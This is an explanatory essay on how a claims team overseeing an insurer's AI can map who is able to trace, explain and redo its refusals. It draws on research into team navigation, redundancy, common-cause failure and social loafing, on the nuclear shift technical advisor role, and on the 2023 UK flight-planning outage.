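The compass heading comes from the ship's magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north in that area. If the compass shows 40 degrees, deviation is 2, variation is 14 and the landmark lies 90 degrees to the right of the bow, the true bearing is 146 degrees.

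The team must do three additions for each bearing and nine for each position, all within about three minutes. While the ship holds a steady heading, the first three terms are the same for every landmark, so someone can add them once and pass on the total, which reduces the nine additions to five. The difficulty of the work therefore depends on who adds which terms, and in which order.

The team found a stable arrangement without planning one. Hutchins reports that it searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out, then settled on the kind of arrangement a designer might have hoped for. Much of the division of labour came from individuals responding to the immediate demands of their own tasks. In Hutchins's account, the team as a whole discovered the solution before any individual member did. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading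 guide to the book's chapter on the incident, likewise says that no picture of the team's overall activity guided the changes.

The members could adapt like this because they knew a lot about each other's work. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of another of Hutchins's papers, attributes the robustness of navigation teams to a large overlap in what their members know. People work their way through different positions, and they can see and hear enough of their colleagues' work to step in. Hutchins uses the term *horizon of observation* for the part of the work that a member can see or hear.

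This story should give a lead only limited comfort, because it is one incident and the team went through a chaotic phase first, while the ship was moving. The sailors also all understood at least part of the calculation, so they had knowledge to reorganise. If the insurer's AI stopped, the three reviewers could divide the work differently and still not know how to judge a leak.

The larger theory behind these studies is also open to dispute. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, Shalizi objects that the evidence comes from one task on a couple of US Navy ships and mostly confirms common sense. He sees no reason to treat the team itself as something that thinks. He regards the chart as a tool for the sailor in charge, whereas Hutchins treats it as part of the team's thinking. Whether the knowledge belongs to the team or to its members, the lead still needs to find out what would be missing if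 a particular person left.

### What changes when the AI does the early steps

Suppose that before the insurer brought in its AI, claims handlers learned their work much as navigators do. A newcomer started by collecting documents. After some months she began reading photographs and plumbers' reports for a senior colleague, then applied the exclusions to small claims, and eventually priced repairs. The team's two experts learned this way. When one of them sees a strange refusal, she can think of several mistakes that could have caused it, because she has made some of them herself.

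The AI now collects the documents, reads them and applies the exclusion. The three reviewers joined after it took over these steps, and their first job was to approve the final letter without ever having done the earlier work themselves.

As a result, the same people no longer always have both access and knowledge. The reviewers see refusals all day but don't know how a leak is judged. The experts know, but one of them has no login for the system that shows what the AI received. The navigators got both together because their earlier jobs had taught them how the data arose, whereas the insurer has to supply access and knowledge separately.

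Newcomers also lose chances to learn. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6* describes how experienced navigators shape tasks so that novices can start doing useful work. When software does all the simple tasks, beginners have no useful work to start with, and somebody has to set aside real claims for them to practice on. Beginners also overhear less. On the bridge, a recorder repeats each bearing aloud, and a correction can teach everyone within earshot. The AI reads a plumber's report silently, so nobody sees its mistakes or learns from them.

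The plotter can guess what a bearing taker did because he would have made the same kind of mistake, but even experts lack this advantage with the AI. Someone who has read plumbers' reports for ten years knows that "old corrosion" on the outside of a pipe needn't mean a slow leak, but she can't know from that experience that the AI treats the two words as decisive. She can judge what the result should be, but to find out why the AI got it wrong, she needs to re-run the file, or have a colleague do it if she can't.

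### Knowing who knows what

The expert can ask the engineer for that re-run only if she knows he can do it. Psychologists call a team's shared knowledge of who knows what *transactive memory*. Daniel Wegner introduced the term in the 1980s, partly to describe how couples rely on each other to remember things.

*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) tested whether this knowledge helps a team do its work. Students learned to assemble a radio from a kit, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in a group of three. Those who had trained together kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone were put into new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes.

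All the students had received much the same instruction, so the difference came from what they had learned about each other. The researchers used video recordings to score how far members specialised in remembering different parts of the job, how smoothly they coordinated and how much they trusted each other's knowledge. These scores accounted for the advantage of training together. Three students working on a radio kit are very different from an insurance team, and the experiment spanned only a week. Still, it suggests that the engineer and the experts would learn less about what each other knows if they took separate courses, so they should work through a few refusals together.

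Knowing whom to ask is of little use if the person asking and the person answering can't understand each other. An engineer may tell an expert that the model's output flipped when he removed a span of text, and she may not realise that he has found the cause of the refusal. *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *representational overlap* for what people's and machines' representations of a task have in common. One of its examples is a malware-protection company, where software has to sort far more suspicious files than analysts could open. An analyst needs to be able to take a file apart by hand to have findings of her own to compare with the software's verdict.

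Seifert and Hutchins point out that overlapping knowledge requires training several people in the same thing. A team in which everybody knew everything would also lose the variety of perspectives that helps it notice different errors. The engineer and the expert need to share perhaps a dozen ideas, such as what a re-run is and what the exclusion covers, but they don't need to be able to do each other's jobs.

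### Building the coverage table

The lead can now combine this in a *coverage table*, which shows which team members can reconstruct each step of a decision, and how deeply. She makes one table for each class of decisions, starting with refusals.

She takes the steps from a few real decision records, because process manuals tend to describe how the work was supposed to go. According to AcaWiki's summary, the real division of labour on the bridge looked very little like the official one. For a refused claim she finds five steps: collecting the file, reading the evidence, finding the policy wording in force, applying the exclusion and pricing the repair. The AI never prices the repair when it refuses a claim, but a person who redoes the claim and decides to pay will need to.

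For each step, she then checks every member against the four conditions. This is her result for applying the exclusion:

| Member | Access | Knowledge | Attention | Perspective | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Full | Has judged leaks by hand | Has hours set aside | The pipe | Trace, explain, redo |
| Expert B | Claim file only, no logs or re-runs | Has judged leaks by hand | Has hours set aside | The pipe | Redo |
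| Each reviewer | Full | Has never judged a leak | About seven minutes a refusal | The letter | Trace |
| Engineer | Full | Knows the model, not the exclusion | Has time on request | The data | Trace |
| Compliance officer | Full | Knows the wording, not leaks | Has time on request | The clause | Trace |
| Lead | Full | Has never judged a leak | None to spare | Complaint totals | None |

If three reviewers share 200 refusals a day and do nothing else for eight hours, each has about 67 to approve and about seven minutes for each one. That is long enough to see what happened in a case but much too short to decide it again, which takes half an hour.

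The lead can use the first three conditions to work out what closing each gap would take. Expert B lacks only access, so a login and a day of practice with re-runs would let him explain refusals. Freeing up a reviewer's time means hiring someone or checking fewer letters. Missing knowledge is the hardest gap to close, because people gain it only through practice. Everybody has a perspective, so for that condition the lead writes down what each person tends to look at and worries if everyone who covers a step looks at the same thing.

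With all five steps filled in, the table for refusals looks like this. T stands for trace, E for explain and R for redo.

| Step | Lead | Expert A | Expert B | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Engineer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the file | – | T, R | R | T, R | T, R | T, R | T, E | T |
| Read the evidence | – | T, E, R | R | T | T | T, R | T, E | – |
| Find the wording | R | T, E, R | R | T | T | T | T | T, E, R |
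| Apply the exclusion | – | T, E, R | R | T | T | T | T | T |
| Price the repair | – | R | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The letters don't build on each other. Expert B can decide whether the exclusion applies but can't trace how the AI applied it, while the engineer can trace that but isn't able to decide whether the exclusion applies. The lead lists each depth separately because a single score from one to three would hide this difference.

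No column is complete. Expert A's comes closest, but she can't explain why the AI received one set of files and not another, for instance when an upload failed and a photograph went missing. Only the engineer can explain that. The team can explain and redo a refusal as long as both of them are there.

### Counting departures

Software developers use the term *truck factor* for the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before a project was in serious trouble.

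Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's history of changes. They first give every developer a score for each file:

**score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)**

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else made. Creating a file raises the developer's score about as much as making seven later changes to it. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file.

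The algorithm then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Of 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 65 percent had a truck factor of one or two. The researchers asked developers about the results, and in 84 percent of the usable answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had picked out the main authors. They were as positive about the truck factor itself in only 53 percent, perhaps because a project can survive the loss of its main authors if others can learn the code in time.

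The lead can use the same idea, but she should stop counting departures as soon as any required step is uncovered. A software project may get by for a while with a third of its files orphaned, but a refused claim has to pass through every step, so one uncovered step is enough to keep the team from answering the policyholder.

For refusals, the team must be able to explain the four steps that the AI carries out and redo all five steps, which makes nine requirements. Under the software rule, at least three people, such as both experts and the engineer, would have to leave before more than half of these requirements were uncovered. Under the stricter rule, one departure is enough. If expert A leaves, nobody can explain how the AI applied the exclusion and nobody can price a repair. If the engineer leaves, nobody can explain what the AI received. Giving expert B his login would remove only one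 of these three weak points, within a day.

AI makes it unreliable to fill in the table automatically from activity logs, as the algorithm does with code. A developer who asks an AI to write a new file and saves the result under her own name gets credit for creating it. With one recorded change, she scores 4.555 and counts as the author, even if she hasn't read a line. The formula relies on people knowing the code saved under their names, which was a reasonable assumption when they had to write it themselves.

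An approval log at the insurer would mislead the lead in the same way. The three reviewers' names are on every refusal letter, so a count of names would rank them as the team's top experts on refusals. The team would appear to have three people covering this step, although it is the one they understand least.

### Checking what people say they can do

Asking people is quicker than any of these methods, and the lead did that first. Her first version of the table showed more people who could decide without the AI whether the exclusion applied than the one above does. Six of the eight (both experts, all three reviewers and the compliance officer) had said they could. In a short test, only the two experts could.

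The reviewers believed what they said. They had read thousands of refusal letters that clearly explained why the exclusion applied, and the reasoning had come to feel like their own. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, found the same kind of mistake with everyday objects. They asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out step by step how one worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. The overconfidence was much weaker for facts and for procedures, such as how to bake a cake. If the same holds for claims, the lead should be most suspicious of people who say they can *explain* a decision.

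Her test takes each person about two hours:

1. Find the model version and the policy wording behind one old refusal, in ten minutes.
2. Read the record of a second refusal, together with the results of several re-runs, and say in 20 minutes what caused it and whether the policy supports it.
3. Decide three more claims from the original files in 90 minutes, without seeing the AI's answers, and give a reason and an amount for each.

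For all eight people, that comes to 16 hours, or two working days for one person. The team should use claims it has already examined closely. These should include sound refusals as well as mistaken ones, or people will soon learn to overturn everything. Someone who tosses a coin for each of three claims has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, so the reasons matter more than the verdicts. A person who reaches an unexpected result should still pass if she can defend it from the policy and the photographs.

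The experts shouldn't write the questions and mark their own answers. Each can mark the other's, with an outside claims adjuster to settle disagreements. In the example team, this revealed a gap neither expert had mentioned. Expert B had said he could price repairs, and his method was correct, but his prices were five years old and his total was far too low. Expert A, who still disputed builders' invoices every month, knew the current price of a floor.

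The test also showed that Reviewer 3 could assess photographs of damage as well as the experts, although she had said she couldn't. She had this skill because she had once worked for a plumbing firm. She still couldn't apply the exclusion, but she had much less to learn than the other two reviewers.

It takes a full drill to show whether people would manage during an outage with complaints piling up, because a two-hour test on a quiet morning can't recreate that pressure. Test results also go out of date, so the lead should put a date in every cell and retest the cells that a change affects: the *explain* entries when the vendor replaces the model, and the *redo* entries when the insurer rewrites the exclusion.

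## Choosing how many people must be able to reconstruct

The insurer's team can explain and redo a refused claim only while both expert A and the engineer are available. The obvious remedy is to have a second person who can do each step that depends on one of them. How much this helps depends on what each person and their backup have in common, and on whether either puts in less effort because the other is there.

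### The case for spare people

The political scientist Martin Landau opens *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an airline flight he took that made an emergency landing with a faulty rudder. The pilot later told Landau that he had been able to compensate because of other features of the aircraft. Landau wanted government offices to have the same kind of spare capacity, but administrative reformers tended to treat any overlap between offices as waste.

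Landau's argument relies on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) describes his solution, which was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's conclusion that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

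Suppose each person on the claims team fails to find the cause of a wrong refusal in a fraction *p* of cases. If these failures are independent, *n* people all fail in *p*^*n* of cases. With *p* = 0.2, one person misses 20 percent of the causes, two people both miss 4 percent, and three all miss 0.8 percent.

Spare people help even more when a decision has several steps. If each of the five steps in a refusal has one person who reconstructs it correctly nine times in ten, the team gets all five right only 59 percent of the time. With two independent people on each step, that rises to 95 percent, provided the team can tell which of them is right.

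Landau also valued duplication as a way of noticing errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors. Because expert A knew the current repair prices, the lead discovered that expert B's were outdated.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), found plenty of duplication on US Navy aircraft carriers, both to check decisions and to provide backups in case a unit failed. While an aircraft is landing, many people hear and confirm the same information over several channels, so somebody should notice if a critical item is out of place. For backup, most officers know several jobs besides their own, because space on a ship is tight and the Navy can't simply add people. Units also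 normally work below capacity so that the rest can absorb the work if one drops out, a strategy the researchers call "stressing the survivor".

The insurer could do this with its two experts. Redoing a daily sample of 16 refusals takes eight hours. If each expert spends four hours on the sample and four on work that can wait, either can redo all 16 when the other is away. If both have a full day of urgent work, neither can do much to cover for the other.

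The carrier study describes organisations that were already performing well and doesn't compare them with carriers that had less redundancy. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), add that the researchers watched peacetime operations, when a carrier had slack and could delay or divert aircraft. Landau and Chisholm, in *The arrogance of optimism* (1988), recommend looking first for the failures that would do the most damage and adding redundancy there, rather than duplicating everything.

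### When people fail for the same reason

In June 1982, volcanic ash clogged and stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. They restarted once the plane had lost height and left the ash cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Downer uses the incident to show why engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of spare parts.

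The ash was a *common-cause failure*, meaning one cause that disables several supposedly independent people or parts at once. To allow for such causes in the claims team, let *b* be the share of each person's failures that come from a cause everyone shares. The chance that all *n* people miss the reason for a refusal is then about

***bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n***

The first term covers failures that everyone shares, and the second covers cases in which everyone fails for separate reasons. With *p* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the first term is 0.1, and for two people the second is 0.01. Both people therefore fail in 11 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third person shrinks only the second term, which lowers the total to about 10 percent, and adding more people cannot lower it below 10 percent.

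| Share of failures with a common cause (*b*) | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 10.1% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 15.3% | 15.0% |

If two people have *b* = 0.5, their lead would gain more from halving what they share than from hiring a third person like them.

People who oversee an AI can make the same mistakes because they share tools, training and sources. If the insurer's dashboard shrinks the photographs until nobody can see the fixed panel in front of the pipe, everyone who relies on the dashboard will think the policyholder could have noticed the leak. Two experts who took the same course may have learned the same outdated reading of an exclusion. If both ask the same AI assistant to summarise the plumber's report, and the summary leaves out where the pipe ran, both will miss that detail. A different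 AI model might leave it out too. Some files are also hard for almost anyone to reconstruct, such as a claim with no photographs.

Similarity has advantages too, which makes it hard to give up. In *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, Bakx (2010) studied the two-person crews of Apache attack helicopters in a European air force. The pilots backed each other up extensively, and their similar training and shared unit helped them work as a team. But Bakx notes that this similarity can also make it hard for one pilot to offer the other a fresh view, and she advises against trusting blindly in the second person.

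Engineers try to keep a part and its spare from failing for the same reason by designing the spare differently or giving it different information. Navigators use different information when they compare a satellite position with one taken from landmarks. Downer reports that different designs make systems safer than identical spares, though less safe than fully independent parts would. Parts can also fail together because the same people maintain them. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff serviced all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks. For twin-engined aircraft that cross wide oceans, airlines must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

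The lead can estimate *b* by testing the two experts, but not from their job titles alone. She gives both the same 50 old refusals whose causes the team already knows, and has each of them work alone. Suppose each misses ten. If their failures were unrelated, they would have about two misses in common. If they have five or six in common, *b* is around a half. Aviation regulators can't rely on this method because they want safety-critical parts to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory can run a test that long. Claims handlers fail often enough to measure, although 50 cases give only a rough figure.

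### The side effects of adding people

More spares can even make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the plane would be lost on about 2.8 percent of flights. With four, all the engines would almost never fail on the same flight, but the risk of an explosion would nearly double, so the plane would be lost on about 3.9 percent of flights.

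On a claims team, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a person who wrongly overturns a decision or wrongly changes the system, as Knight Capital's technology team did. People who can reconstruct decisions often have the power to do this, and each additional person with that power adds to the risk. The lead can reduce the risk by giving only some of the people who investigate decisions the power to act on what they find.

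Someone also has to decide between conflicting findings. The figure of 4 percent for two independent people assumes that the team will recognise the true cause whenever one of them finds it. A few re-runs may show which explanation is right, but there is no such test for a fresh decision. If two independent experts each decide a fifth of claims wrongly, they will disagree on 32 percent of them, and the lead, who must then choose, has never judged a leak herself. With three experts she could go by the majority, as von Neumann did with his machines. The majority would still be wrong on 10.4 percent of claims, although all three experts would be wrong on only 0.8 percent.

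Safety measures can lead people to take more risks. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan calls this *overcompensation* and lists it as one of three ways extra guards could make a nuclear site less secure, along with common-cause failures and guards who leave the work to each other. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring, or rubber seal, behind the first. Leveson and colleagues write that confidence in the second seal contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, when the first seal's failure led to the second's. At the insurer, a lead might raise the limit for unchecked payments because she now has two experts taking samples.

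Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the site vulnerable to a common-cause failure. The simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, since real data on security failures are scarce.

Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard. For the insurer, this could mean no longer letting the AI refuse claims under the gradual-leak exclusion. If 16 of the 200 daily refusals depend on that exclusion, one expert could decide them all, but it would take her whole day. This would prevent the error rather than improve her chance of finding it later.

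### Why people do less when they share a task

People often make less effort when they share responsibility for a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that there were no public data on how strong the effect was and that other assumptions gave very different results. The table below shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds if their failures are otherwise unrelated.

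| Guards | Each addition costs everyone 15 points | Each addition leaves everyone 85% as effective | Each addition leaves everyone 95% as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three columns, but the effect of a third differs between them. Bunn thought Sagan's version the least plausible, because experienced people around the world protect facilities with large guard forces. He recommended using exercises to find out how extra guards affect security.

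People can behave like this without being lazy. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) presents an economic model in which each member of a team weighs the effort of checking against a punishment that everyone receives if an error gets through. One person's effort makes less difference in a larger team, so everybody does less. Whether a larger team still catches more errors depends on how fast the effort grows as people become more thorough. If every halving of a person's miss rate takes the same additional effort, the benefit of adding checkers is exactly cancelled by the drop in each person's effort. Someone who misses 20 percent of errors alone will then miss about 45 percent with a partner, and the pair together will again miss 20 percent.

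For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), the psychologists Cymek, Jahn and Manzey at the Technische Universität Berlin measured how 36 participants, nearly all of them students, supervised an automatic system in a simulated chemical plant control room. Over 144 trials in about 48 minutes, the participants also did two other tasks and could check each of the system's diagnoses by opening two sets of raw data. Some worked alone, while the others believed that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system and that only their joint result would count.

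People working alone made 112.28 full checks on average. People in pairs made 84.56 each, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125.00 trials, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone.

The second person may still have added something. If both partners had worked as hard as the people on their own and had picked their checks independently, they would have covered about 137 trials. The pairs achieved roughly half of that gain, and the experiment was too small to tell a modest improvement from chance. More worryingly, people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people in pairs checked slightly less, and the pairs' advantage had largely gone after the first two of 12 blocks.

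The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they found. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the task and expected no feedback on their own work found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and as a team they did no better than one person. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback afterwards performed about as well as people working alone, and two of them together did better than one. This result is the most useful to a team lead, because individual feedback costs far less than another expert.

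Loafing also occurs when people check one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products in turn. When the second person could see that the first was making almost no errors, she checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than someone inspecting alone. The researchers had expected this, since her effort seemed to add little. This is a good reason not to show a second checker what the first one found.

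The 2023 study replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked on boards that the robot had already marked, and the robot was right until the last of four blocks, when it missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups took their time and looked at almost all of every board. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot paid less attention to what they looked at. The people working alone may also have done better because they had more practice, after three blocks of finding defects without help. In either case, a log of time spent and areas viewed would not have revealed the problem.

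According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, Skitka and colleagues found in an older experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), that crews of two were no less likely than individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or to miss an event that the automation had not reported. The study didn't measure how much each person checked, so loafing is only one possible explanation.

There is little other evidence. A systematic review by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare, and four of them involved proofreading. The Berlin participants also knew that researchers were watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch says she would expect motivation to fall much more in longer, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Daily sampling of refusals fits that description. Loafing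 is probably less likely when one expert's name is on the reply to a complaint, although none of these experiments tested that kind of work.

### How many people the claims team needs

The lead should add a second person wherever the first could be away for longer than the deadline allows. The team has 12 days to find and stop a repeated error among refusals, which is shorter than a two-week holiday, so every step of a refusal needs two people at each depth the team has to cover. To meet this requirement, Expert B needs his login and a current price list, and one of the reviewers needs to learn from the engineer how to explain a missing file. One person is enough for payments of up to €200 because the team has a month to produce a trace.

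The two experts should normally redo different claims. Suppose each misses a fifth of the wrong refusals they see, and half of those misses have a common cause. In eight hours, the experts can redo 16 refusals once or eight refusals twice. If one refusal in 20 is wrong, 16 single checks give them a 48 percent chance of catching at least one error, compared with 31 percent for eight double checks. Single checks also discourage loafing, because each expert knows that nobody else will look at the claim.

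Two people should examine the same claim when a single mistake would be too expensive, as with payments above €50,000. This is the main reason to train a third person. If each expert is away on 15 percent of working days, two experts are both present on only 72 percent. With three, at least two are present on 94 percent. Emergency repairs need a third person too, because someone has to be reachable within two hours. With only two people, both would be away on five or six working days a year, and more if they both take time off during school holidays.

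A third person adds most as a checker if her mistakes differ from the experts'. Suppose she misses 40 percent of causes, twice as many as an expert, but for unrelated reasons. The three together would then miss about 4 percent, compared with 10 percent if the third person were another expert with the same background. Reviewer 3, who used to work for a plumbing firm, is a good candidate once she has learned to apply the exclusion. Because she uses the same dashboard as the experts, the three would actually miss somewhat more than 4 percent.

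When two people investigate the same refusal, the lead can keep their investigations independent by giving them different starting points. One starts with the logs and re-runs, and the other starts with the original photographs and a call to the plumber. Only one of them may use the AI assistant. Each person saves a finding under their own name before they compare notes.

Individual feedback requires cases with known answers, because real errors are too rare to use for scoring people. An expert who redoes eight refusals a day will find about two wrong ones a week. The lead can add one old claim a day to each expert's pile without saying which it is, and tell each expert privately how many they judged correctly. She should count correct findings rather than time spent or files opened, because those measures would have made the circuit-board inspectors look equally careful. The extra claim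 takes each expert half an hour a day. If both experts receive the same old claims, the lead will have 50 shared cases after ten weeks, enough for a first estimate of how often both misjudge the same claim.

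## Naming a person whose job is reconstruction

Busy teams tend to put off redoing sampled refusals and finding out why the AI got some of them wrong. To make sure the work happens, the lead can appoint a *designated reconstructor*, a named person whose job includes reconstructing decisions and who has the time, access and training for it. American nuclear power plants have tested this kind of post the longest.

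### An engineer on every nuclear shift

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The crew on duty misread the situation. More than two hours later, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to provide a *Shift Technical Advisor*, an engineer who assesses abnormal events and advises the shift supervisor but has no command authority. In a circular, NRC (1981) warned that plants' procedures often failed to define the advisor's duties, and that advisors and supervisors needed a clear working relationship. DOE (1998), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, lists specific duties. Before each shift, the advisor reviews the state of the facility and the day's planned work. In an accident, the advisor judges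 whether the procedures are working and recommends changes.

By 1984, the regulator wanted to let one person be both the advisor and a senior operator, who is licensed to direct work in the control room. Its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, endorsed this in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). One member, Jesse Ebersole, dissented. He conceded that some of the "new, green" advisors might do more harm than good in a control room, but he thought the crew needed a third party who saw things differently. He believed such a person in the cockpit would have prevented the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet into a bridge in Washington. David Ward, the acting chairman, didn't want an engineer acting as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. He preferred supervisors with engineering degrees, supported by an engineering group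 on call.

The regulator's staff checked Ebersole's example, and NRC (1984) replied that, according to the lead crash investigator, a third crew member would not have prevented the accident. This weakened the analogy but revealed little about control rooms, where the staff partly agreed with Ebersole. They accepted that someone with both jobs would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective, but thought the person's operating experience and better acceptance by the crew would make up for it. The combined role became an official option in 1985, and the NRC encouraged plants to adopt it the following year.

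### How the advisors performed

A few years later, the NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) provided some evidence on who was right. Investigators went to 16 plant sites after 17 incidents, usually within three days, and interviewed the operators. They picked incidents in which human performance seemed important, so the sample isn't random, and they describe their analysis as essentially expert opinion.

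They concluded that the combined role had made crews perform worse. When a relief valve stuck open at the Dresden plant in Illinois, the person who was directing the control room became the advisor, and his superior took over. The advisor spent much of his time phoning state and local authorities. The superior gave a mistaken instruction about the valves that release steam, and nobody corrected it. Because of the combined role, the crew had lost its independent view and one of its senior operators.

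Advisors with no other job did better in some of the incidents. At Diablo Canyon in California, one watched the safety display after the reactor shut down and told the supervisor about a serious warning that was probably false, because other instruments showed the pumps were delivering water. The investigators found him helpful even though he was apparently inexperienced and didn't normally work with that crew. The crew at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which had a dedicated advisor and a separate person for communications, also did well. But that crew had practised its emergency duties in training, so the advisor alone doesn't explain its performance.

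Often someone other than the advisor saw what the crew had missed. At Crystal River in Florida, a dedicated advisor was helping to diagnose a fall in pressure when a manager overseeing the start-up suggested closing a valve, which stopped the fall. At Catawba in South Carolina, an engineer who had come to the control room on other business remembered a notice about a similar problem and helped the operators see their mistake. The NRC study links these cases to the psychologist James Reason's work on human error. In the simulated emergencies that Reason drew on, operators noticed none of their own mistaken diagnoses, and only people with "fresh eyes" found them.

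The engineer at Catawba was there by luck. Designating someone makes a team less dependent on such luck, but only if that person is free when something goes wrong. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, some plants gave their advisors other duties, such as leading the fire brigade or handling communications during an emergency. When Vermont Yankee made its advisor the fire brigade leader, NRC staff objected that a fire could itself cause the kind of event the advisor was there to assess.

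Other plants let the advisor work on call. The NRC found this arrangement at 20 of the 79 sites with dedicated advisors, and its staff doubted that on-call advisors would know enough about the plant's current state. The NRC closed the issue in 1996 without adding requirements because it found too little basis for general rules.

### The air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

An air traffic failure in Britain shows what can happen when the people who understand a system are on call or work for another company. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NERL, the company that controls aircraft en route over the UK, lost its automatic system for processing flight plans. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, commissioned a panel to investigate. The system did not use AI, but the panel's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes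 in unusual detail how a team tried to reconstruct a decision while the disruption grew.

The decision was the system's automatic shutdown. The system had received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed through British airspace. The airline's plan included a point coded DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. A European system then added more points along the route, including Deauville in France, which is also coded DVL. When NERL's software searched for the point where the flight left British airspace, it found Deauville, checked the code against the original plan and matched it to Devil's Lake. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived. The software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching the controllers.

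A backup system took over, received the same plan and did the same thing. Both were down within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies and were in separate rooms, but they ran identical software, so this was a common-cause failure.

Controllers still had data for the next four hours of flights. Staff could enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NERL told the panel that after about two hours there are too many changes to enter by hand, so it has to restrict flights. To reach 80 percent of the automatic system's capacity, it would need some 200 more staff at £10.75 million a year, and it expected them to make more errors. The panel accepted that a full manual substitute wasn't justified.

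Everything therefore depended on finding the cause quickly. NERL had four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers were always on site, but each covered 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers each knew roughly five systems well and were on call at home on public holidays. Level 3 engineers knew the design in detail but had no on-call roster, and Level 4 was the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft.

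The first two times in this timeline come from the news site Newswav's *Engineer’s password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024), and the rest from the CAA review.

| Time since the failure | What happened | What caused delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Level 1 engineer on site begins checks at once | General knowledge of many systems |
| 34 minutes | Someone contacts the Level 2 engineer at home | The system could not readily verify the engineer's password |
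| At least 2 hours | The Level 2 engineer arrives to do a full restart | Remote attempts had failed, and the journey took 90 minutes |
| About 2 hours (10:43) | NERL formally contacts the European network manager, and flight restrictions start at 11:00 | – |
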